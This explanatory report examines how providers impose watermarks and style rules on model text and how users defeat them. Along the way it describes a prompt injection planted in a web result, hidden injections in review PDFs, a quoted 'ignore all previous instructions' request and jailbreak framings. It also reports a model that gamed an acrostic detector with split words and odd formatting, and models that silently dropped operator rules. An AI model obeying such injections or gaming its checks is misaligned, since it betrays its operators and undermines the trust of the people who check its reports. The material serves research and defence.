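# Robustness of text watermarks and style rules against users who control the prompt

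## What a provider can impose on a model's text and what a user controls

A large language model generates text by continuing other text. A user types a request, called the prompt, and the model continues it with a reply. The provider, the company that runs the model, may want the reply to have properties the user didn't ask for. It can set style rules, which are instructions about form, such as to answer in French, stay under 100 words or never mention a competitor. Operators, the businesses that build products on a provider's model, also write their own style rules. The provider can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a detector later recognise the text as machine-written.

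Watermarks are now in everyday use. Google began using its SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini in 2024 (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). Anthropic announced a similar watermark for its Claude models in August 2026, as European marking duties took effect, and *TextSeal2* (2026) also lists OpenAI's textGrain as deployed. Some users would rather have text without watermarks or style rules, and they control much more than the prompt.

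### How a model draws its words

Models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The machine-learning educator Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, puts the vocabulary of a current model at about 250,000 tokens. To produce one token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then divides exp(score) for each token by the sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary. This gives probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The provider's software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

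Raschka gives four possible continuations of the unfinished sentence "The weather today is cold and", with invented probabilities: "gray" 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%. Software that always picks the most probable candidate (greedy decoding) would write "gray" every time. Most services instead sample by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 yields "gray", one between 0.5 and 0.8 yields "overcast", and so on.

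Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature and then applies the softmax, so a value below 1 favours the leading candidate and a value above 1 helps the stragglers. For the weather sentence the effect looks like this:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 68% | 50% | 38% |
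| overcast | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| gloomy | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| cloudy | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Entropy | 1.17 bits | 1.65 bits | 1.89 bits |

The last row shows entropy, which measures how much choice the distribution leaves. Entropy is the sum, over all candidates, of −p log₂ p, where p is a candidate's probability. Four equally likely words would give 2 bits, and a certain word gives 0. The entropy after "The capital of Germany is" is close to 0. When Raschka drew 10,000 times from a distribution with "Berlin" at 99.9%, "Berlin" came up 9,997 times. A distribution like that has an entropy of just over 0.01 bits.

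A statistical watermark depends on entropy, meaning that the model must have more than one plausible next word. The model chooses among those words using random numbers, which computers generally make from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a mark that changes only the source of the randomness. A secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice, in place of an arbitrary generator. A reader who sees "gray" or "overcast" has no reason to suspect either word, but someone with the key can check whether a long run of such choices matches what the key would have produced. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so the key can't affect the choice.

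### What reaches the model

A chat window displays a conversation as separate messages, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens. Software called a chat template joins the messages into "a single flat token sequence", as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, and ends it with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the natural continuation is a reply. The markers are reserved vocabulary entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that they indicate structure and have no meaning of their own. The model learns to parse them in training. The markers are not standardized, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records quite different tokens for the same role in different model families.

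The usual message roles are system, user, assistant and tool. The system prompt comes first, with standing instructions from the provider or operator, and the user's message follows. An attached document may arrive inside the user's message or as the output of a tool that fetched it. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes a notation for what a model receives. The notation puts "external input, observations, tool results" under the user role and has a separate tool role for structured results.

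Users rarely see the system prompt. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, found that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell the model not to reveal them. They also reproduce an example that shows why roles need a ranking. A user asks for a basketball score, the model searches the web, and one result contains a command to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. A command planted in material the model reads is called a prompt injection. The model should ignore it and report the score. Providers train models to do this with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions above the user's and both above text in documents.

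The model's ranking of operator and user instructions is a tendency it learned in training. The operator's "answer formally" and the user's "drop the formality" are both tokens in the same input sequence, and both affect the reply in the same way, by shifting the next-token distribution.

### Three places where a constraint can act

A provider can write a constraint into the instructions, build it into the drawing of tokens, or apply it to the finished text.

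Instructions are the easiest of these to impose and the most flexible, since a provider can put anything expressible in words into a system prompt and change it at once by editing the text. Neumann and colleagues document several rewrites of the system prompt of Grok, xAI's assistant, within one week of July 2025. Providers impose most style rules this way. They can also impose a watermark of sorts by telling the model to add some detectable feature to its writing (an instructed watermark). However, instructions work only to the extent that the model follows them.

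A provider can restrict which tokens are drawn without relying on the model to follow instructions, because the code that draws them runs outside the model. If the provider sets a token's probability to zero, the token cannot appear, whatever the user's prompt says. Statistical watermarks mostly work at this stage. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by where they intervene: some raise the scores of certain tokens, some reshape the probabilities, and some leave the probabilities largely unchanged and control how tokens are drawn from them. A few schemes instead alter the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, which changes the probabilities the model produces.

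A prompt cannot stop the sampling code from using its key, but it does shape the distribution the code samples from, which gives the user indirect influence over the watermark. *TextSeal2* describes watermarking as removing a fraction of each token's entropy, so little can be removed when entropy is low. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), makes the same point about a prompt that demands one fixed response, which the provider could watermark only by failing to follow the request. Ordinary proofreading is similar. According to Anthropic, the watermark can appear only in the few corrections and may be too faint to detect.

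After the model finishes a reply, a program can count its words, search it for banned terms, and ask the model to try again. The program can also add a watermark, as older methods did. Zhao and colleagues list altered spacing and Unicode characters, swapped synonyms, and rearranged sentences as examples. Reformatting removes marks made of spacing or odd characters.

### What the user can do, and what the user lacks

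The user's powers, in rising order of the effort and equipment they take, are these:

1. Wording one prompt. Anyone with a chat window can do this. The prompt may contradict a style rule outright, or ask for a kind of text that leaves little entropy.
2. Sending many prompts. The user can compare replies and choose each new prompt in the light of earlier answers, which is adaptive prompting. With enough replies, statistics may betray which tokens the key favours; Li and colleagues call this stealing. If the user can also query the detector, a good deal depends on how many checks it allows and whether it returns a bare yes or no or a score.
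3. Changing the sampling settings. Interfaces for programmers may expose temperature, top-k (draw only from the k likeliest tokens) and top-p (draw only from the likeliest tokens that together reach a chosen probability). This can matter directly. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark when any of these differs from its default.
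4. Editing the output. The user can delete, replace and reorder words, or ask for extra material with the intention of cutting it out afterwards.
5. Running another model. A second model that carries no watermark can rewrite the text from start to finish. Raschka expects people to do exactly this with models on their own computers, and expects the result to read slightly worse.

Prompts, repeated queries and sampling settings go through the provider's service, which can log, limit or refuse them. Users edit and rewrite the text after it has left the service.

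The user has neither the key nor the sampling code as the provider runs it. The general method may be public. Google, for example, has released an implementation of SynthID-Text, which anyone can study on a freely downloadable model with their own key. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot inspect how strongly a deployed sampler applies the mark, below what entropy it switches off, how the company manages its keys, or where it sets the detector's threshold. The user therefore cannot tell which words carry the evidence and has to guess which ones to change, including many that do not affect detection. This makes removing the mark harder, but Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker can remove or forge a mark without recovering the key.

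### Success, and how a detector decides

A watermark counts as removed only if the text passes as unmarked and still does the job the user wanted it for, since anyone can avoid a watermark by discarding the text and writing something else. The same holds for style rules, where a reply in the forbidden language is useful only if it also answers the question. This condition can change which attack looks best. In Li and colleagues' experiments on web text, rewriting only suspicious-looking passages removed marks most often, but plain rewriting by a language model did best when the result also had to pass an automatic quality check. Some attackers instead attempt spoofing, which means making text carry a provider's watermark although the provider's model did not write it.

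Counting a reply's words shows whether it broke a length limit, but detecting a watermark requires a statistical test. The detector starts by assuming the text is unrelated to the key, computes a score for how well the words fit the key's pattern, and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked passages it flags, and its detection rate is the share of marked passages it flags.

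A simplified example shows how passage length, false-positive rate and detection rate are related. Suppose the key designates half of all tokens as favoured at each position, and the sampler raises their probability just enough that they make up 60% of watermarked text. Text written without the key contains about 50%. A human passage of 200 tokens therefore contains about 100 favoured tokens, and chance raises the count to 117 or more in roughly one passage in a hundred, so a threshold of 117 gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. Watermarked passages of that length average 120 favoured tokens and reach the threshold about 69% of the time. If the false-positive rate is held near 1%, the detection rate drops to about 16% for 50-token passages and rises to nearly 100% for 800-token passages.

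The same arithmetic gives a first idea of the user's task. An 800-token marked passage has about 480 favoured tokens against a threshold of 434. A user who swaps words blindly, so that each new one has an even chance of being favoured, must replace close to 60% of the passage before the average count falls to the threshold. (Real marks are often more fragile than this, because each depends on the few tokens before it and one changed word upsets its neighbours too.)

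A detector's advertised error rate may not hold for the key a provider picks or the kind of text being checked. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, point out that many guarantees hold only on average over all possible keys, whereas a provider picks one key and uses it on everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a provider that picks the tenth key will wrongly flag 10% of human text. They tested 1,000 keys per scheme at an advertised rate of 1%. Their reconstruction of textGrain (OpenAI's detector is not public) averaged about 1%, but some keys had more than double that rate on several collections of text. With its threshold set on ordinary web text, SynthID performed well on similar web text, but the average key wrongly flagged over a third of unwatermarked Python code samples. Dao and colleagues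 suspect but cannot confirm that Google uses the version of SynthID's detector they tested.

A provider that worries about false accusations can require more evidence before flagging text. For schemes whose guarantee holds on average over keys, Dao and colleagues propose running the test at a false positive rate of 0.0025% when the target is 1%. In their experiments, this kept the false positive rate within the target for every key. For most schemes it reduced detection only slightly on passages of 1,000 tokens, though the loss grew as passages got shorter. The proof does not cover SynthID's calibrated detector, and the fix does not extend to it. The stricter threshold also unintentionally helps users who try to remove a watermark, because they have to remove less of it to avoid detection.

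The provider controls the watermark key and the code that generates the text, while the user controls the prompt and the text once it is generated. Experiments, and in some cases proofs, can establish which of the user's powers defeat which kinds of constraint, and how much less useful the text becomes as a result.

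## Style rules in the system prompt and users who contradict them

Suppose the operator of a poetry website uses the system prompt to tell the model to write only in lowercase, and a user asks for a poem about the sea in all capitals. The model can't follow both instructions, and the operator's has an advantage only because the model was trained to prioritise system prompts over user messages.

### How a model learns to rank instructions

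Ordinary software enforces permissions with explicit checks. Before deleting a file, for example, a program looks up whether the user may delete it, and stops if not. A language model has no such check, so developers train it on examples in which instructions conflict.

One of these examples could come from the poetry site, with the lowercase rule in the system message, the request for capitals in the user's message, and a lowercase poem as the preferred answer. Training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make each token of the preferred answer more probable. If the model initially gives "THE" an 80% chance of opening the poem and "the" a 10% chance, one adjustment barely changes those probabilities. Thousands of examples with different rules, topics and wordings can change them substantially. If training goes well, the model also follows the operator's instructions over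 the user's in conflicts that none of the examples contained. Developers can also have the model write several answers, score them, and train it to make answers like the better ones more probable. For a lowercase rule, a few lines of code can do the scoring.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on synthetic conflicts of this kind in 2024. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several later variants. One adds a learned label to every token, showing whether it came from the system prompt, the user or other data. The model still needs training to act on these labels.

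All this training produces a probability, and a lowercase rule has to hold at every token. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of slipping into capitals, a 300-token reply would come out clean only about 74% of the time. (Real slips cluster, because a reply that has begun in lowercase tends to continue that way.)

### Binding rules and defaults

If the system prompt says "write in lowercase" and the user asks for a poem in capitals, a model that writes the poem in capitals may or may not have failed. The operator could have meant the instruction as a fixed rule, or as a default for when the user expresses no preference.

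OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, resolves such conflicts by ranking instructions. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, those of the developer (OpenAI's term for the operator), those of the user, and finally a set of guidelines. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. When two messages of equal rank conflict, the later one wins. Under this order, the model should return the poem in lowercase. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in August 2026, and the summaries of those revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the order.

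One of the *Model Spec*'s examples involves an instruction that is close to a style rule. An operator sets up a mathematics tutor to give hints and never full solutions. When a ninth-grade student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the correct reply is another hint.

Most of OpenAI's own style preferences are guidelines, its lowest-ranking instructions. They include a professional tone, Markdown formatting and no unprompted swearing. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it. Someone who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual greeting back, and a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. By contrast, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, so that they don't change with the mood of a conversation.

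The same sentence can therefore be a default or a binding rule, depending on who wrote it. "Be professional" is a default when it comes from OpenAI's guidelines, and any user can change it. When an operator writes it in a system prompt, it takes precedence over the user's instructions. The *Model Spec* also tells the model to consider the intent behind an instruction, so an operator that wants lowercase only as a default can add "unless the user asks otherwise". The model fails only when it breaks a binding rule, so giving capitals to a user who then asks for them isn't a failure. Some of the test results below are hard to interpret because a system prompt instruction without such a qualifier doesn't make clear whether it is a default or a binding rule.

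### What happened when researchers set the two against each other

Lowercase rules, word limits and required keywords are easy to test because a program can check the reply. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models on 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In the style-rule tasks, the system message contains formatting rules, and the user's message contains a request and a formatting rule that contradicts them. The paper also runs the tasks with no contradiction, and with everything merged into a single user message, to distinguish failures caused by the conflict from an inability to do the task.

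The models could follow the rules, but their scores dropped sharply when the user contradicted the system prompt. On the single-turn tasks, GPT-4o scored 89.0 with everything in one message, 85.6 with separate messages that agreed, and 49.5 when the messages conflicted. Over the same three settings, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 88.3 to 82.9 to 14.3, and Claude 3 Sonnet from 80.9 to 68.4 to 10.8. Over all nine tasks, which also included guarding a password and using tools, GPT-4o averaged 70.0 in the conflict setting, and the best open model, Qwen-2 72B, averaged 47.8. Zhang and colleagues think OpenAI's hierarchy training probably explains GPT-4o's lead.

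Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the lowercase conflict and five others: English against French, long against short, many sentences against few, and two conflicts over keywords. They combined 100 writing tasks with the six pairs of rules and ran each pair in both directions, for a total of 1,200 prompts. Running both directions matters because a model that tends to write in lowercase would seem to follow the system prompt whenever the system prompt required lowercase. A reply in mixed case counted as following neither rule. The table shows how often each model followed the system prompt's rule and not the user's.

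| Model | One rule, no conflict | Conflict, plain system rule | Conflict, emphasized system rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

The last column is the fairest test. A model could reasonably treat "Your response should contain at least 10 sentences" as a default to drop when the user wants fewer than five. In the emphasized version, Geng and colleagues added "You must always follow this constraint", which leaves little doubt that the rule is binding, yet the best model still broke or missed it in more than a third of replies. In the plain setting, the models acknowledged the conflict in only 0.1% (Qwen) to 20.3% (the larger Llama) of replies, so in most cases neither the operator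 nor the user would have learned that the model had dropped an instruction.

Models have improved a good deal since then. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 32 model configurations five times each on tests that included 499 scenarios in which a user challenges a rule in the system prompt. On average, the models kept the system's rule in 84.6% of these scenarios, and in 84.5% of those where the rule was about language, wording or format. When the user's request was compatible with the rule, the average was 96.6%.

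McCauley and colleagues varied how strictly the system prompt stated its rule. The plain version only gave the rule. The hardened version added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, and the strictest version also dictated the refusal the model should give. On 99 scenarios that all three versions shared, with the user asking outright for a violation, selected models kept the rule this often:

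| Model | Plain rule | Hardened rule | Hardened rule with set refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.4% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.5% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

An extra sentence or two in the system prompt removed most of the failures. Some of those failures may have occurred because models reasonably treated a bare rule as a default, in which case the middle column is the better measure of disobedience. The scores drop in the last column partly because a model had to give the prescribed refusal as well as keep the rule to pass, so DeepSeek's 41.1% doesn't show that it broke the original rule more often.

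Whether the user's request was direct or indirect mattered less on average. A direct request asked the model to break the rule, for instance by saying a forbidden word. An indirect request was an ordinary one that would normally lead the model to break the rule, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the forbidden word was "example". On the poetry site, the user might indirectly request a rule violation by asking for a list of common acronyms. Compliance with the rules averaged 85.8% for direct requests and 83.1% for indirect ones. Grok 4.20 dropped from 96.3% to 86.3%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 52.1% to 57.9%. An indirect request hides the conflict, so a model that handles open defiance well may still break a rule when the task looks harmless.

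Comparing scores across benchmarks is risky because the conflicts and the scoring differ. Still, the gap between GPT-4o's 47% on plain rules and GPT-5.4's 98% is so wide that test design is unlikely to explain it, and an old model retested in 2026 did as badly as before. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 41 new pairs of conflicting format and style rules. The model followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts, about what Geng and colleagues had found.

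Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on pairs of conflicting rules, one in the system message and one in the user message. They wrote the system message in five styles, from a bare statement to an appeal to authority, and the user message in five styles, from a bare statement to a jailbreak framing meant to talk the model out of its rules. This gave 25 combinations for each pair of rules and, with 50 writing tasks and the control conditions, 114,800 prompts per model. Every model followed a single rule at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed it. When rules conflicted, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

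One control isolated the effect of placing a rule in the system prompt. The researchers put both rules in the user's message and recorded how often the model followed the first. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which the model followed the same rule when it was in the system prompt and the user contradicted it. A model that favours whatever comes first would score about zero. Gemma 4 31B scored +45 percentage points, so it followed a rule much more often when the rule was in the system prompt. Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation, scored +2, possibly because its chat template has no system role and puts the operator's text in the user's message. Two Llama models scored −29 and −26, which means they followed a rule less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came first in the user's message. The smallest Gemma 4 model scored −3, so newer models don't always give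 more weight to the system prompt.

Wording reduced compliance most in models that already gave the system prompt only weak priority over the user. The jailbreak framing cut the two Llama models' compliance to 2% or less under every system style, while Gemma 4 31B's compliance stayed high in all 25 combinations. An appeal to authority in the system prompt raised the compliance of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, by 27 points but did almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B. An operator therefore can't make up for missing training with a sterner prompt.

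The same team recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to predict whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user. The best classifier reached 97% accuracy, with both outcomes weighted equally. A classifier given only the rules in conflict, which side gave which rule and how each side worded them reached 80%. So even though the model nearly always sides with the user, its activations contain a signal of which instruction it will follow. This suggested that someone could manipulate the signal directly.

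### Changing the model: more training, or steering

A provider can train a weak model further on examples of conflict between the system prompt and the user. Balp-Straffon and colleagues note that in earlier work of this kind, trained models often refused more requests and often learned a superficial shortcut instead of a real distinction between roles. For example, a model might learn to obey whatever is at the start of the prompt, which fails when an operator's instruction appears elsewhere.

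OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow its published rules. Training lags behind revisions of the document, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. To measure this gap, OpenAI runs 596 test prompts covering 225 specific points in the *Model Spec*. The company reports broad improvement over successive models, though a small part of that improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

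Steering changes a model's internal numbers, called activations, while it writes, without changing its parameters. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at one layer, pointing in the direction that their classifiers associated with following the system prompt. On four conflicts, with broken text excluded, compliance rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. They tested each conflict in both directions, which gave eight cases. Compliance ended above 65% in six cases and barely changed in the other two. Much stronger steering made the model repeat itself. Oddly, the direction that best separated the two outcomes on these four conflicts raised compliance to only 15.6%. The direction that worked was an average of four classifiers, one trained on each conflict.

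Zeng and colleagues did better with a method called V-Steer, which works on the model's attention heads. These are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head adds up one vector v per earlier token, multiplied by a weight α that reflects how relevant the token is, so its output is the sum of α·v over the prompt. V-Steer runs in three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt once, and the software estimates how much the operator's rule and the user's contradictory instruction each contribute, through each head, to the likeliest first token of the reply.
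2. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, the software multiplies the stored vectors of the operator's rule by a factor above 1, and those of the user's instruction by a factor below 1.
3. The model writes its reply from the edited vectors, at nearly normal speed, because the edit happens only once.

On the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, V-Steer raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that followed the operator's rule from 6.8% to 83.5% with plain rules. Its best result was 92.0%, for Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 4.9% in the same setting without steering. Scores with steering ranged from about 70% to 92% across the three models and four settings tested. These gains required no retraining, but even in the best case, 8% of replies did not follow the rule.

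V-Steer also needs software to mark which words state the rule and which contradict it. Test prompts have a known structure that makes both easy to find. With a simpler method of locating them, results usually changed little, but in one setting Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 79.2% to 49.0%. In a real conversation, the contradiction may be spread over several messages or only implied, as in the request for acronyms. V-Steer strengthens whichever passage the software marks, and Zeng and colleagues used it to make models favour an instruction attributed to an intern over one attributed to a chief executive.

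### Enforcing a rule outside the model

Training and steering change token probabilities but don't guarantee lowercase. A provider can guarantee it by making the sampling code reject every token that contains a capital letter. Suppose the user presses for capitals and the model gives the first word of the poem these probabilities: "THE" 80%, "the" 10%, "The" 8% and "a" 2%. The code sets "THE" and "The" to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 12%, which leaves "the" at 83% and "a" at 17%. No wording of the user's prompt can produce a capital. In this example the restriction also cuts the entropy from 0.99 to 0.65 bits, which leaves less room for a statistical watermark.

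This is called constrained decoding, and it suits rules that software can apply while the model is writing. To guarantee valid JSON, a data format with strict punctuation, the software tracks which brackets are open and permits only tokens that can lead to a valid ending. A forbidden word is harder to block because the model may assemble it from several tokens. Length limits are easy to enforce, but enforcing them can make the text worse. If the software stops the model after 50 words, it may cut off a sentence, and if it blocks the end marker until word 300, the model may add padding.

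The guarantee covers only the rule as written in the software. A filter for a competitor's name won't catch the name spelled with hyphens between the letters, or a description that clearly identifies the company. The software can also make the text worse by forcing the model to use continuations to which it assigned low probability.

Alternatively, the provider can let the model finish, check the reply with a program, and have the model try again if the check fails. If the model follows the rule in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.845, the average for format rules in McCauley and colleagues' tests, three attempts all fail about 0.4% of the time. At p = 0.02, the rate for the two Llamas under the jailbreak framing, they all fail 94% of the time. Averages overstate how well this method works, since some prompts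 may fail on nearly every attempt while others never do. Retries also take time and computing, and they fit poorly with services that show a reply word by word as the model writes it.

Retrying alone doesn't guarantee a reply that obeys the rule, but a provider can add a fallback. If the fifth attempt fails, the software sends a fixed message that obeys the rule, such as an apology in lowercase. Every reply the user sees then passes the check, though not every reply is useful. The poetry site can more simply convert the finished text to lowercase, which takes one line of code and does little harm to a poem. It would do more harm to a chemistry answer, where Co is cobalt and CO is carbon monoxide.

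Such checks could cover a large share of what operators ask for. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, cite a study of real developer prompts in which more than 80% of the output constraints were objectively verifiable, such as required fields, length limits and forbidden words. Their own tests show that checking is worthwhile even when users don't contradict the rules. They wrote 600 prompts, most with nested rules, such as a report whose summary section must contain a one-sentence subsection that mentions a given term. The best of seven leading models satisfied every rule in only slightly more than half of the prompts. Their checker finds each section before testing it. A checker that searched the whole report for the term would pass a reply that mentioned it elsewhere but left out the section.

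Tone is different because no program can decide for every possible text whether it is warm or suitably professional, and people disagree about borderline cases. Mao and Chen describe methods that use a second model to steer each token choice toward a desired attribute, which makes the attribute more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A provider can also have a language model judge the finished reply. McCauley and colleagues used one to check rules such as staying on topic or not disparaging a brand, and its pass-or-fail verdicts matched human labels on all 300 replies they compared. A perfect score on 300 replies is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%.

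If a system retries until a judge accepts the reply, even a judge with a 1% error rate can let through many replies that break the rule. Suppose a user's wording leaves the model writing in the right tone on only 2% of attempts, and the judge accepts every good reply but also 1% of the bad ones. In 10,000 attempts the judge would accept 200 good replies and 98 bad ones, so about a third of the accepted replies would break the rule. A lowercase checker doesn't make such errors, so every reply it accepts is in lowercase, however many attempts that takes.

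None of these remedies work after the text is delivered. A user who receives the poem in lowercase can capitalize it in a word processor, or ask another model to make a formal letter chatty. For most style rules this hardly matters to the operator, which cares about what appears on its own site. But it matters a great deal when the rule is meant to leave a lasting mark on the text, such as a closing line disclosing that a machine wrote it.

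### Whether users should be able to override an operator's style

The operator's case is strongest when something depends on the form of the reply. If a program reads the model's output as JSON, a user who gets the model to write prose breaks the product. The mathematics tutor loses its purpose if a student can order it to give the answer. Operators also have a commercial interest in a consistent voice, which companies already expect from the people who write for them. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude and argues in the *Model Spec* that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive in an open market.

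That argument holds only if users can see the rules and go elsewhere, and many can't do either. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and people don't choose the chatbot that their employer, bank or government office uses. When Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, respondents overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. They also wanted meaningful control, though what they considered meaningful varied with the behaviour in question. A survey that small is weak evidence about the public at large, and it doesn't measure the burden such control would place on operators. But some style requests are more than a matter of taste. A reader with dyslexia may need short sentences, and a user with limited English may need plainer language or a different language.

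OpenAI tends to favor users over its own preferences. It places as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic, but it lets operators be as strict about style as they like. One could defend this difference by arguing that an operator knows its product and OpenAI doesn't, but that is harder to argue when the operator has never thought about which of its rules need to be binding.

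Because users can usually change a text's tone in seconds, a strict rule on tone is fairly pointless, but it is also a small imposition. The rule is hardest on users who can't easily restyle the text themselves, and they overlap with those who most need a different style. An operator can protect its product and still accommodate these users by enforcing in code the few rules the product depends on and stating in the system prompt that the model should drop the others when a user asks.

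## Watermarks made by instructing the model

A rule about form can also serve as a watermark. Suppose the poetry site's operator tells the model to start the lines of each poem with letters that spell a secret word. Readers see an ordinary poem, but the operator can recognise its own poems by checking the first letter of each line. This is an instructed watermark. It requires only a way to get text into the model's prompt, not access to the code that draws the tokens, so teachers and conference organisers can try it on models they don't control.

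### Four patterns and how to count them

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, studied four such instructions:

- The model adds invisible Unicode characters, and the detector searches for them.
- The model uses words from a secret list more often than it otherwise would.
- The model favours words that begin with certain letters.
- The model writes an acrostic, in which the first letters of successive sentences spell a secret string.

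Invisible characters are the easiest to detect but rarely survive reformatting. For favoured words and initials, the detector compares the number of matching words with the number expected by chance. It computes z = (X − np₀) / √(np₀(1 − p₀)), where n is the number of words, X the number that fit the pattern, and p₀ the share that would fit in ordinary text. Suppose the secret letters begin 40% of ordinary words, and a 200-word answer contains 110 such words instead of the expected 80. Then z is 30/6.9, or about 4.3. If each word were independent, unmarked text would reach 110 about once in 75,000 passages. False positives are more common than that because words in real text aren't independent. An article on penguins, for example, has many words that start with p.

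The false positive rate is easier to calculate for an acrostic. If the operator chooses a string of eight letters at random, the probability that the first letters of a person's first eight sentences match it is one in 26⁸, or about one in 209 billion, whatever that person's writing habits. Models make mistakes, so the detector might accept one wrong letter. Then 201 strings would match instead of one, raising the probability to about one in a billion.

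### Which instructions models can follow

The arithmetic helps only if the model follows the instruction. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 500 open-ended questions, leaving out invisible characters. The table gives detection rates for some of the models at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Favoured tokens | Initials | Acrostic |
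|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 54.9% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-14B after special training | 94.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

Most of the results in the first column are only slightly better than flagging 1% of passages at random. An acrostic constrains only the start of each sentence, while a list of favoured tokens requires a slight bias throughout the answer, which no untrained model managed. Gemini 3 Pro followed the initials rule so heavily that its writing suffered. Its answers had a perplexity (a measure of how surprising another language model finds a text) of 67.6, against 3.5 to 13.6 for the other untrained models, and an automatic judge gave them the lowest marks in the test.

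Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they raised the scores of the right tokens directly in one copy of the model, then trained a second copy, which saw only the written instruction, to produce the same probabilities. In the second, they rewarded the second copy for answers with a high detection score. When they skipped the first stage, the model learned to split words and add odd formatting so that the acrostic's letters fell where the detector checked for them. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, so a teacher or conference organiser still depends on the provider.

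### Hidden instructions in papers under review

In peer review, experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some reviewers upload the PDF to a chatbot and submit what it writes, even where the rules forbid this. The organisers can't see the reviewer's prompt, but they supply the PDF, and its text becomes part of that prompt.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, used this opportunity to plant a watermark by prompt injection. Their hidden instructions made the model add one of three marks to its review:

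- A made-up citation, which combined one of 9,999 common American surnames with a year from 2014 to 2024. This gave 109,989 possibilities.
- A set opening of five short parts, each drawn from a list of interchangeable words or phrases, with 1,200 possible combinations.
- A technical term in quotation marks, drawn from the 1,000 rarest keywords in papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

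They hid the instruction as white text on a white page, as small text in French, or through a font that displays different characters from those stored in the file. With such a font, a person can see a harmless line where the chatbot's software extracts a command. (For the main font tests they used Wingdings, which displays letters as symbols.)

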